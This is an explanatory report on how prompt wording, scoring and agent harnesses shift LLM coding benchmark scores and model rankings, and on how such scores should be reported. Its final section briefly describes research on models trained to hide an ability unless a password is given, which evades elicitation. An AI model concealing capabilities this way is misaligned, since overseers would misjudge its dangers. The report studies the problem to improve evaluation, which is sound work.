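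A change of prompt doesn't always change the ranking of real models. In the 27-prompt experiment of Jadhav and colleagues, the four models without built-in reasoning rank the same by all four scores, with GPT-4.1 first, followed by GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Only the reasoning model o3-mini moves. It is last with the plain prompt, though that score was probably an artifact, and first by best score, one problem ahead of GPT-4.1.

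Comparing one model's best score with another's plain-prompt score can make their ranking appear to reverse when it has not. GPT-4o-mini's best score, 84.8%, is higher than GPT-4o's plain-prompt score of 79.3%, but GPT-4o scores higher in every like-for-like comparison. A developer makes this mistake by tuning the prompt for its own model and running a competitor's model with a standard prompt.

### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

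Suppose a model's true score is 85% with each of 27 prompts. On 164 problems, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so some scores will be above 85% by luck. If the errors were independent, reporting the highest score would overstate the model's ability by two standard errors on average, or almost 6 points.

The errors are not independent, because all the prompts are tested on the same problems. Only the errors specific to each prompt can make one of them look best. The earlier example, in which prompts A and B produced different results on 17 problems, gives a rough idea of the size of these errors. If that is typical, the difference between two equally good prompts has a standard deviation of √17, or about 4.1 problems, which is 2.5 points. Dividing by √2 gives 1.8 points for each prompt, and the best of 27 equally good prompts would score about 3.6 points above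 the average.

In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1's best score was 2.1 points above its average over all 27 prompts, so the prompt that produced it may be no better than the others. GPT-4o-mini's best score was 6.3 points above its average, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck.

The bias grows with the number of prompts, so trying more prompts on one model than on another also distorts a ranking. The best score from five equally good prompts is on average about 1.2 standard errors too high, and the best from 100 is about 2.5 too high. If the prompt-specific standard error is 1.8 points, a team that tries 100 prompts on its own model and five on a rival's gives its own model an average advantage of more than 2 points.

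The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and measure the score on another. Splitting HumanEval in half leaves 82 problems for the final score, which raises the standard error for a model that scores 85% from 2.8 to 3.9 points. Researchers can recover most of the lost precision by choosing a prompt on each half, testing it on the other, and combining the results. The combined score measures the whole tuning procedure rather than a single prompt, since the two halves may lead to different prompts.

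A small set of problems is a poor basis for choosing a prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of questions, using three open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. The models used greedy decoding, so the results differed between samples only because the questions did. With 200 general-knowledge questions per sample, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt in each of the five samples. With 200 school maths problems per sample, the rankings for Phi-3-mini agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91, but three different prompts still came first across the samples.

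Du and colleagues found that the unstable ranks were mostly among prompts with similar scores, while the bad prompts stayed near the bottom. Picking the wrong prompt as the best therefore often makes little difference to the score. They also tried selecting prompts by their average score minus a penalty for variation between samples. On a sample left out of the selection, prompts chosen this way did better than those chosen by the plain average in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight.

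### From one prompt to many

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between a label and its text. Their tool, FormatSpread, searches for the best and worst layouts and reports the difference between their scores, called the *spread*. With just ten random layouts per task, the median spread over 53 classification tasks was 7.5 points, and the largest exceeded 70.

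They also measured how often a new layout reversed a comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under another layout 14% of the time. Both orders were statistically significant on 1,000 questions in 76% of these reversals, so significant reversals happened about 11% of the time. Reversals were equally common between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, but both orders were significant in only 47% of them.

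To test wording rather than layout, Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase task instructions, checked the paraphrases by hand, and kept about 175 to 240 for each of 25 tasks from two benchmarks. For 15 of the tasks, they found two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. This exaggerates how much rankings usually change, because they searched thousands of pairs for the one with the least agreement and tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions. Their measure of agreement across all the paraphrases is more informative. On a scale where 1 means the ranking is the same under every paraphrase, agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on harder reasoning tasks.

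Testing every prompt on every problem is expensive. With 100 prompts, HumanEval would require 16,400 programs per model. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, tests a small, balanced selection of prompt-question pairs and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it gives each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and models the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

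The method assumes that a better prompt raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, and that a harder question lowers it for every prompt. It estimates these effects from the tested pairs, then predicts the missing results and computes each prompt's score. On multiple-choice questions, it accurately estimated percentiles of the scores across 100 prompts, using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two prompts in full. Extreme percentiles needed more data than the median.

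Polo and colleagues didn't test the method on code, but if it worked as well on HumanEval, about 330 programs could replace the 16,400. The simple formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every problem, but in code studies, changing the prompt often fixes some programs and breaks others. The formula could still estimate an average score well, but it would poorly predict which problems a prompt affects.

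In their data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall score of 15 open models with each of the 100 prompts, although many models' scores on individual subjects varied by around 10 points.

### Do better prompts change the leaderboard?

Later studies compare rankings before and after tuning the prompts. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, maths and medicine, and the rankings changed on five of the benchmarks. On a medical calculation benchmark, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. With 1,000 questions, a 0.6-point lead is too small to show which model is better, but the loss of o3-mini's 13-point lead is a clear change.

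Most of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the average over all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Automatic prompt optimizers added only 0.1 points. The standard prompt had no such instruction, which put models that don't reason by default at a disadvantage against o3-mini. The optimizers used data separate from the test set, but the "best" of the five prompting methods is the one with the highest test score, which leaves a small selection bias.

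Sadjoli and colleagues found larger changes among five unnamed models from 2024. They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after tuning the instructions. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when as many pairs of models swap as keep their order, and −1 when every pair swaps. It averaged 0.23 over eight datasets and was 0 for writing database queries, the task closest to code generation. They ran each optimization only once, so luck in the tuning may account for some of the swaps. Tau also counts a swap between two nearly tied models as much as one between the best and the worst.

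In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the large changes in rank between prompts occurred among mid-ranked models with similar scores, while the strong and weak models stayed apart. Tau between the rankings from different prompt versions averaged 0.68, which suggests a fair amount of reshuffling. However, the typical model's overall score varied by only 0.034 between prompts, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best and worst of the 15 models.

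*TREAT* (2025), a framework for evaluating code models, averages scores over several prompts. Scores for finding vulnerabilities, writing tests and reviewing code changed noticeably with the prompt, while scores for translating code and reasoning about it were fairly stable. Averaging is therefore more useful for the first three tasks.

### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators score answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. The researchers instead let the models write their answers and had another model judge whether those answers were correct.

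When a judge model scored the answers to a set of school science questions, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Human raters largely agreed with the judge, so it wasn't just accepting every answer.

The improvement was smaller on difficult graduate-level questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. It reached 0.90 only after the researchers added three commercial models. A ranking looks more stable when it includes models of very different strength, even if the order of similarly strong models still depends on the prompt.

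The scoring method alone can also reverse a ranking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Gemma-4 beat Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% on a cybersecurity benchmark when the evaluator compared option probabilities. When the models wrote their answers, Qwen3.6 won by 85.9% to 45.7%. On another benchmark, the scorer read only the last line of each reply, and changing the prompt style moved scores by up to 40 points, with a median of 7.

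Running code avoids part of this problem, because the harness doesn't have to recognize equivalent wording or compare the probabilities of fixed options. The closest parallel in Hua and colleagues' study is competition maths, where the ordinary scorer already recognized equivalent expressions and the correlation between rankings was 0.96 with either scoring method. Rankings based on running code could be similarly stable if the harness extracts the programs correctly.

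Hua and colleagues did not include code generation, so their argument remains untested on code. To test it, researchers could save several models' replies to a dozen prompts and score them with both a simple and a careful extractor. If the models' order was much more consistent across prompts with the careful extractor, then the scoring caused the inconsistency.

Prompts can change individual answers even when model rankings stay the same. In a human check of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 competition maths problems, only 68% of the problems had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. When Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the questions themselves in *Same Question, Different Answers*, accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

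### Are newer models less sensitive?

Across Jadhav and colleagues' 27 prompts, scores varied by 13 to 15 points for the GPT-4o models and by 6 to 7 for the newer GPT-4.1 models, which had less room to improve. To help show how much that limited room matters, the table separates gains from losses by comparing each model's best and worst prompts with its plain prompt. The last column compares the *odds* of solving a problem (problems solved divided by problems failed) under the best and worst prompts, which makes differences near the top of the scale easier to compare with those in the middle.

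| Model | Net loss with worst prompt | Net gain with best prompt | Best odds ÷ worst odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 problems | 18 problems | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7 problems | 14 problems | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 problems | 5 problems | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 problems | 2 problems | 1.8 |

The worst prompts lowered the newer models' scores about as much as the older models'. Nearly all the difference is in how much the best prompts raised scores. GPT-4.1's range in percentage points is less than half of GPT-4o-mini's, but the two ranges are closer on the odds scale, so the benchmark's ceiling explains part of the difference. The unusually low plain-prompt scores of the GPT-4o models may explain more of it.

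Faghih and colleagues' results also give little sign that newer generations of models handle rewording steadily better. On school maths, average accuracy over all wordings was 3.3 points below the original for GPT-3.5 and 4.3 points below for GPT-4.1. But all 13 models lost between 3 and 7 points, whatever their strength, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps that some paraphrases changed the question despite the researchers' checks. When the researchers took each model's most common result across the wordings of a question, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6%, close to its original 94.0%, which is consistent with a minority of paraphrases causing most of the loss.

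The clearest evidence of lower sensitivity to prompts comes from tests where models had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling on scores can't explain the small differences. In Aali and colleagues' medical calculation benchmark, o3-mini scored between 33.4% and 34.7% with all five prompting methods, while GPT-4o ranged from 15.7% to 27.0%. But the prompts differed mainly in whether they asked for reasoning, which o3-mini does anyway, so it could still be sensitive to other changes.

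*COMPASS* (2025) compares prompts that emphasize correctness, efficiency or both. The results of o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, and o4-mini-high's small changes didn't consistently match what the prompt emphasized. The results of Claude Opus 4, released in the same period, changed more. Switching from the correctness prompt to the efficiency prompt lowered its correctness score from 73.2 to 70.9 and raised its efficiency score from 33.6 to 37.2, but it still ranked below the other two models on efficiency.

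## How should a score that depends on the prompt be reported?

Anyone who publishes a score that depends on the prompt should give the full prompt, the settings and the result on each problem, though most published scores come with much less. With these details, another team can rerun the test and measure how much the score changes when the prompt does.

### What published scores leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, evaluation files and volunteers. They checked whether each result included the minimum settings needed to rerun it, which for ordinary benchmarks are only the temperature and the token limit. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the results. In the 180 cases where a model's developer and an outside evaluator both reported a result on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators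 supplied 16.6% of the settings on average and the developers supplied none.

This check doesn't cover the prompt, so an entry could pass without including any of the text the model received. It may also be too strict in places, because a setting printed in a paper's appendix may be missing from the leaderboard.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and could not tell from their reading which one to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they rated how fully twelve benchmark papers described their tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks, including HumanEval, averaged 0.66. Only two of the twelve fully described how the models were run. The ratings come from a single auditor, and some are debatable. For example,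 the original SWE-bench paper got zero for describing its harness even though it includes its prompt template.

### What another team needs

| What to publish | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The exact string the model received for one problem, including any default system prompt | Describing a prompt as empty when the template inserted a default |
| Model version, provider and date of the run | Comparing two different models that share a name |
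| The chat template | Blaming the model for its replies to the wrong markers |
| Decoding settings, reasoning effort and token limit | Counting replies that were cut off as bad programs |
| The extraction and scoring code | Counting correct programs as failures |
| The number of prompts tried and how one was chosen | Mistaking a lucky prompt for a better one |
| The number of runs and how they were combined | Comparing one attempt with the best of several |
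| The result on each problem with each prompt | Treating a chance difference as an effect |

Saving the first item takes one line of code and would settle many arguments. For example, it would show whether the baseline prompt in Jadhav and colleagues' 27-prompt experiment contained a task instruction. The date matters because, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, providers can switch a name such as "gpt-4o" to a different model without notice.

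Sources disagree about how much of the prompt search researchers should report. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls it unrealistic to report every prompt tried, and recommends that researchers explain how they reached the final prompt and what effect their changes had. Under official guidance from July 2026, evaluators should document every iteration. Readers need to know at least how many prompts were tried, because otherwise they can't judge how much luck contributed to the best score.

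A report should also state its analysis rules. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. When the researchers audited their own ranking, the full order did not hold up. Four other results depended on choices they had not documented, such as how long to wait before classifying a slow model as unavailable.

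A harness can also record simple warning signs for every reply. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), which tests compressed models on code problems, logs whether a reply hit the token limit, how much it repeats itself, how much of the prompt it copies, and whether it contains a function header. In one of the paper's checks, a second computer with the same type of graphics card and software reproduced all 225 answers exactly under greedy decoding. Exact reproduction isn't guaranteed for a commercial model tested through its provider's interface, so the saved replies may be the only way to check the result later.

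### A worked example

Here is how a team might report the score of an invented model on 400 problems.

| Item | Reported value |
| --- | --- |
| Headline score | 78.0% pass@1 (312 of 400), 95% interval 73.9% to 82.1% |
| Prompt | System prompt, task instruction, and a request to explain the approach before the code (full text attached) |
| Choice of prompt | Best of 12 on 100 separate problems |
| Scores of all 12 prompts on the 400 problems | Lowest 73.5%, average 77.1%, highest 79.5% |
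| Generation | One program per problem, temperature 0.2, limit of 4,096 tokens |
| Reading failures | 2 replies hit the limit, 3 contained no program |

The interval doesn't include the effect of changing the prompt, so the team also reports the range of scores across all 12 prompts. Another prompt scored higher on the 400 problems, but the team keeps the prompt it had chosen using separate problems to avoid selection bias.

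Next, the team removes one part of the prompt at a time. The first row repeats the full prompt unchanged to show how much the results vary by chance.

| Prompt | Score | Problems lost | Problems gained | Change in points (95% interval) | Exact p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt, run again | 78.5% | 9 | 11 | +0.5 (−1.7 to +2.7) | 0.82 |
| No system prompt | 77.3% | 14 | 11 | −0.8 (−3.2 to +1.7) | 0.69 |
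| No requested explanation | 79.5% | 10 | 16 | +1.5 (−1.0 to +4.0) | 0.33 |
| No task instruction | 71.0% | 37 | 9 | −7.0 (−10.3 to −3.7) | 0.00004 |

Rerunning the same prompt changed the result on 20 problems, and removing the system prompt changed it on 25. This is little evidence that the system prompt mattered, although the interval still includes a loss of about three points. The gain from dropping the explanation could also be due to chance. The loss from dropping the task instruction is clear even after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

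The team then reads the 37 replies that caused the loss. Suppose 22 of them contain no program because the model commented on the docstring instead. The write-up should report this, since most of the loss would then come from the model doing the wrong task rather than writing worse code.

### One part at a time or every combination?

A removal test works only if everything else stays the same, including the problems, token limit and extraction rule. The team should first check whether the exact strings contain a default system prompt. With a commercial model, it should also rerun the full prompt in the same period, in case the provider has changed the model.

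The number of problems needed depends on how many change result. Let D be the share of discordant problems and d the true change in the score, both as fractions. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, the required number is roughly

n = 7.85 × D / d²

If switching prompts changes the result on 25 of 400 problems, D is 0.0625. Detecting a five-point change then takes about 200 problems, or 400 generations across the two prompts. Detecting a two-point change takes about 1,200 problems and 2,400 generations, far more than the 164 problems in HumanEval.

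A *factorial design* tests every combination of the parts. These are the costs on the 400 problems, with one program per problem:

| Design | Prompts | Generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt only | 1 | 400 |
| Removal table with one repeat | 5 | 2,000 |
| All combinations of three parts | 8 | 3,200 |
| The set of 12 prompts | 12 | 4,800 |
| All combinations of six parts | 64 | 25,600 |

The factorial design is worth the extra generations when two parts of the prompt might have the same effect. Suppose the system prompt and the task instruction both tell the model to return a complete function. Removing only one of them leaves the score unchanged, so a removal table makes both look useless, even though removing both could lower the score sharply. Adding one row with all three parts removed takes only 400 more generations and would reveal such a problem, but it wouldn't show which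 parts caused it.

With three parts, the factorial design estimates the average effect of each part by comparing the four prompts that have it with the four that don't. The random error is half that of a comparison between two single prompts, but the design needs twice as many generations as a four-prompt removal test. Estimating the interaction between two parts combines four scores instead of two, so it takes about twice as many problems to reach the same precision.

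### The case for disclosing the harness

Reports on coding agents need to disclose more. In the same position paper, from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who tested three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, argue that an agent's score measures the model and its harness together. The harness controls what goes into the model's context, including what carries over between steps. They claim that when models are similarly strong and tasks are long, the harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model.

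Their evidence includes these scores, in percent, each an average of two runs:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between harnesses averages 7.8 times the variance between models. But the researchers picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses they had designed to differ, which made a high ratio likely. The same calculation for the nine scores from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where three models ran in three harnesses, gives a ratio of 0.2. The claim does not cover this comparison, because one of the models was clearly weaker than the others. Without that model, the ratio is 0.8, though the remaining two had little room to differ because both solved at least 95% of the tasks.

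Zhang and colleagues also count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models change order. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one successful attempt in 200.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because a reader can't tell whether the harness mattered without knowing what it was. The paper proposes a *Harness Card* with seven headings:

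- **Execution:** the sandbox, file and network access, and time and step limits.
- **Tools:** the tools available, their descriptions and the format of their errors.
- **Context:** how much the model sees, and how the harness shortens or retrieves earlier material.
- **Scheduling:** when the agent retries, returns to an earlier state or stops.
- **Observability:** which logs and traces the harness keeps.
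- **Verification:** how the harness checks replies and the final patch.
- **Governance:** permissions, and the points where a human has to approve an action.

The card's minimum fields do not include the text of the system prompt. A developer could therefore complete the card without reporting the wording that made agents more or less likely to edit code in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's list includes the prompt, either in full or as a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does.

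Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models: running every model in the same disclosed harness, or testing at least two models in at least two harnesses and reporting how much the model and the harness each contribute.

One objection is that better models will make the harness unimportant. The researchers reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, but this shows only that developers keep investing in them. Another objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial because a product combines them. The researchers accept this when the question is which product to buy, but not when someone presents the score as a ranking of models.

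Publishing a configuration file costs almost nothing, so cost is a weak objection to disclosure. Running a grid costs more, though their 1,800 attempts cost only $215.79, or about 12 cents each. Longer tasks and more expensive models would raise the price.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, and the paper mentions only that vendors have "strong competitive incentives" to make their harnesses different. A company that won't publish its prompt could publish a hash of it, which would show whether two scores came from the same prompt but wouldn't let anyone rerun the test. It could also report a second score from an open harness, which outsiders could check.

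Some models also need their own prompt format, as GPT-OSS did when it called tools that its harness lacked. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* gives advice specific to that model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the company's warning that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5. These differences are a good reason not to force one prompt on every model, but using separate prompts makes disclosure more important, because readers need to know how much effort went into each one.

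### Guidance from official bodies and evaluators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

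NAAIMES, a network of nine countries (including the US, Britain and Japan) and the European Union, built on the draft in *Best Practice*, published in July 2026. The guidance says that evaluators should always score different models' replies in the same way, but that whether to give the models the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators testing whether one prompt suits a model better than another should keep everything else fixed, while those testing what a model can do should use a prompt that suits it.

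NAAIMES recommends that evaluators record what they changed in each version of a prompt, why, and what effect it had, and that they keep complete logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring settings and exact code version. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores, because a large gap can reveal a broken chat template.

NAAIMES suggests a default split of 70–80% of the problems for tuning the prompt and 20–30% for the final score. This would work badly for small code benchmarks. On HumanEval, it would leave 33 to 49 problems for the final score, giving a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points for a model that scores 85%. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, however, and says that the absolute number of problems usually matters more.

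METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates spurious failures from real ones. A correct program that the harness parsed incorrectly would be an example of a spurious failure. Evaluators may fix spurious failures even during the final test, but they should try to reduce real failures only on a separate development set and leave any that appear in the final test.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute asks its researchers to share negative results as well as positive ones. Software can do much of the record-keeping, but the logs help outsiders only if evaluators publish them. The institute says its open-source tool Inspect keeps detailed logs and traces of each evaluation and has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests.

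The NIST report AI 800-3 uses statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate different sources of variation. According to NIST, these models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods on data from 22 language models. None of the three benchmarks used in the report tests code generation.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish many of their coding scores in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the default test settings as maximum reasoning effort, default sampling and an average over five trials. This is more detail than most results in Reuel and colleagues' collection include, but it doesn't identify the prompt. Anthropic took competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications instead of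 rerunning the tests, so differences between developers' harnesses may account for part of any gap between models' scores in the card.

The same card shows why evaluators should record which model gave each answer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable's safeguards can pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied reports that this happened in 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command-line shell. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 84.3% for Fable and 88.0% for Mythos, and attributes the difference to these switches. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that Fable was worse at programming.

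*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations could not test the model fully because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Evaluators who keep questions secret to prevent training on them can't publish every prompt, but they can publish the scaffolding with an invented problem in place of a real one.

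### When a score supports a safety claim

Developers and governments also use benchmark scores to judge whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. A working exploit shows that the model can write one, provided that the test is sound and the model didn't copy the answer. This conclusion holds even if it took a long search to find the prompt, but the success rate with that prompt may be an overestimate.

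A failure shows much less than a success. If a model fails the same task in 300 independent attempts with one prompt, its chance of success with that prompt is probably below 1%, since a higher chance would produce 300 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. But these attempts don't show how the model would perform with a different prompt, a larger token limit or better tools. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, scored 36 points lower on SWE-bench Verified in a public harness than in OpenAI's own tests.

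*Capability elicitation* is the search for prompts, tools and other methods that bring out what a model can do. UK AISI says research has found that elicitation can produce gains comparable to training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power. In its protocol, it therefore tells researchers to try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning, and to fix egregious failures.

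Even a thorough search can miss an ability. *The Elicitation Game* describes models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Other prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, did not. Success on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee that prompting would recover a hidden coding ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how well elicitation works as "a messy empirical question".

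A developer who cites a low score as evidence of safety should therefore report how hard it tried to raise the score. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, and that regulators should halt development if developers can't justify such assumptions. That would be a demanding rule, because the paper also says that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well.

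A high score with one carefully chosen prompt doesn't establish that a model reliably behaves well. A single prompt that produces insecure code is enough to disprove the claim that a model always writes secure code. Claude Opus 4.5's results on BaxBench, for instance, depended on whether the prompt included a security reminder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

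Low scores can also become outdated even if the model stays the same. UK AISI lists new agent frameworks and elicitation methods among the developments that can call for further testing. A safety claim based on a low score should therefore give the date of the test and the methods tried, so others can tell when to repeat the test.
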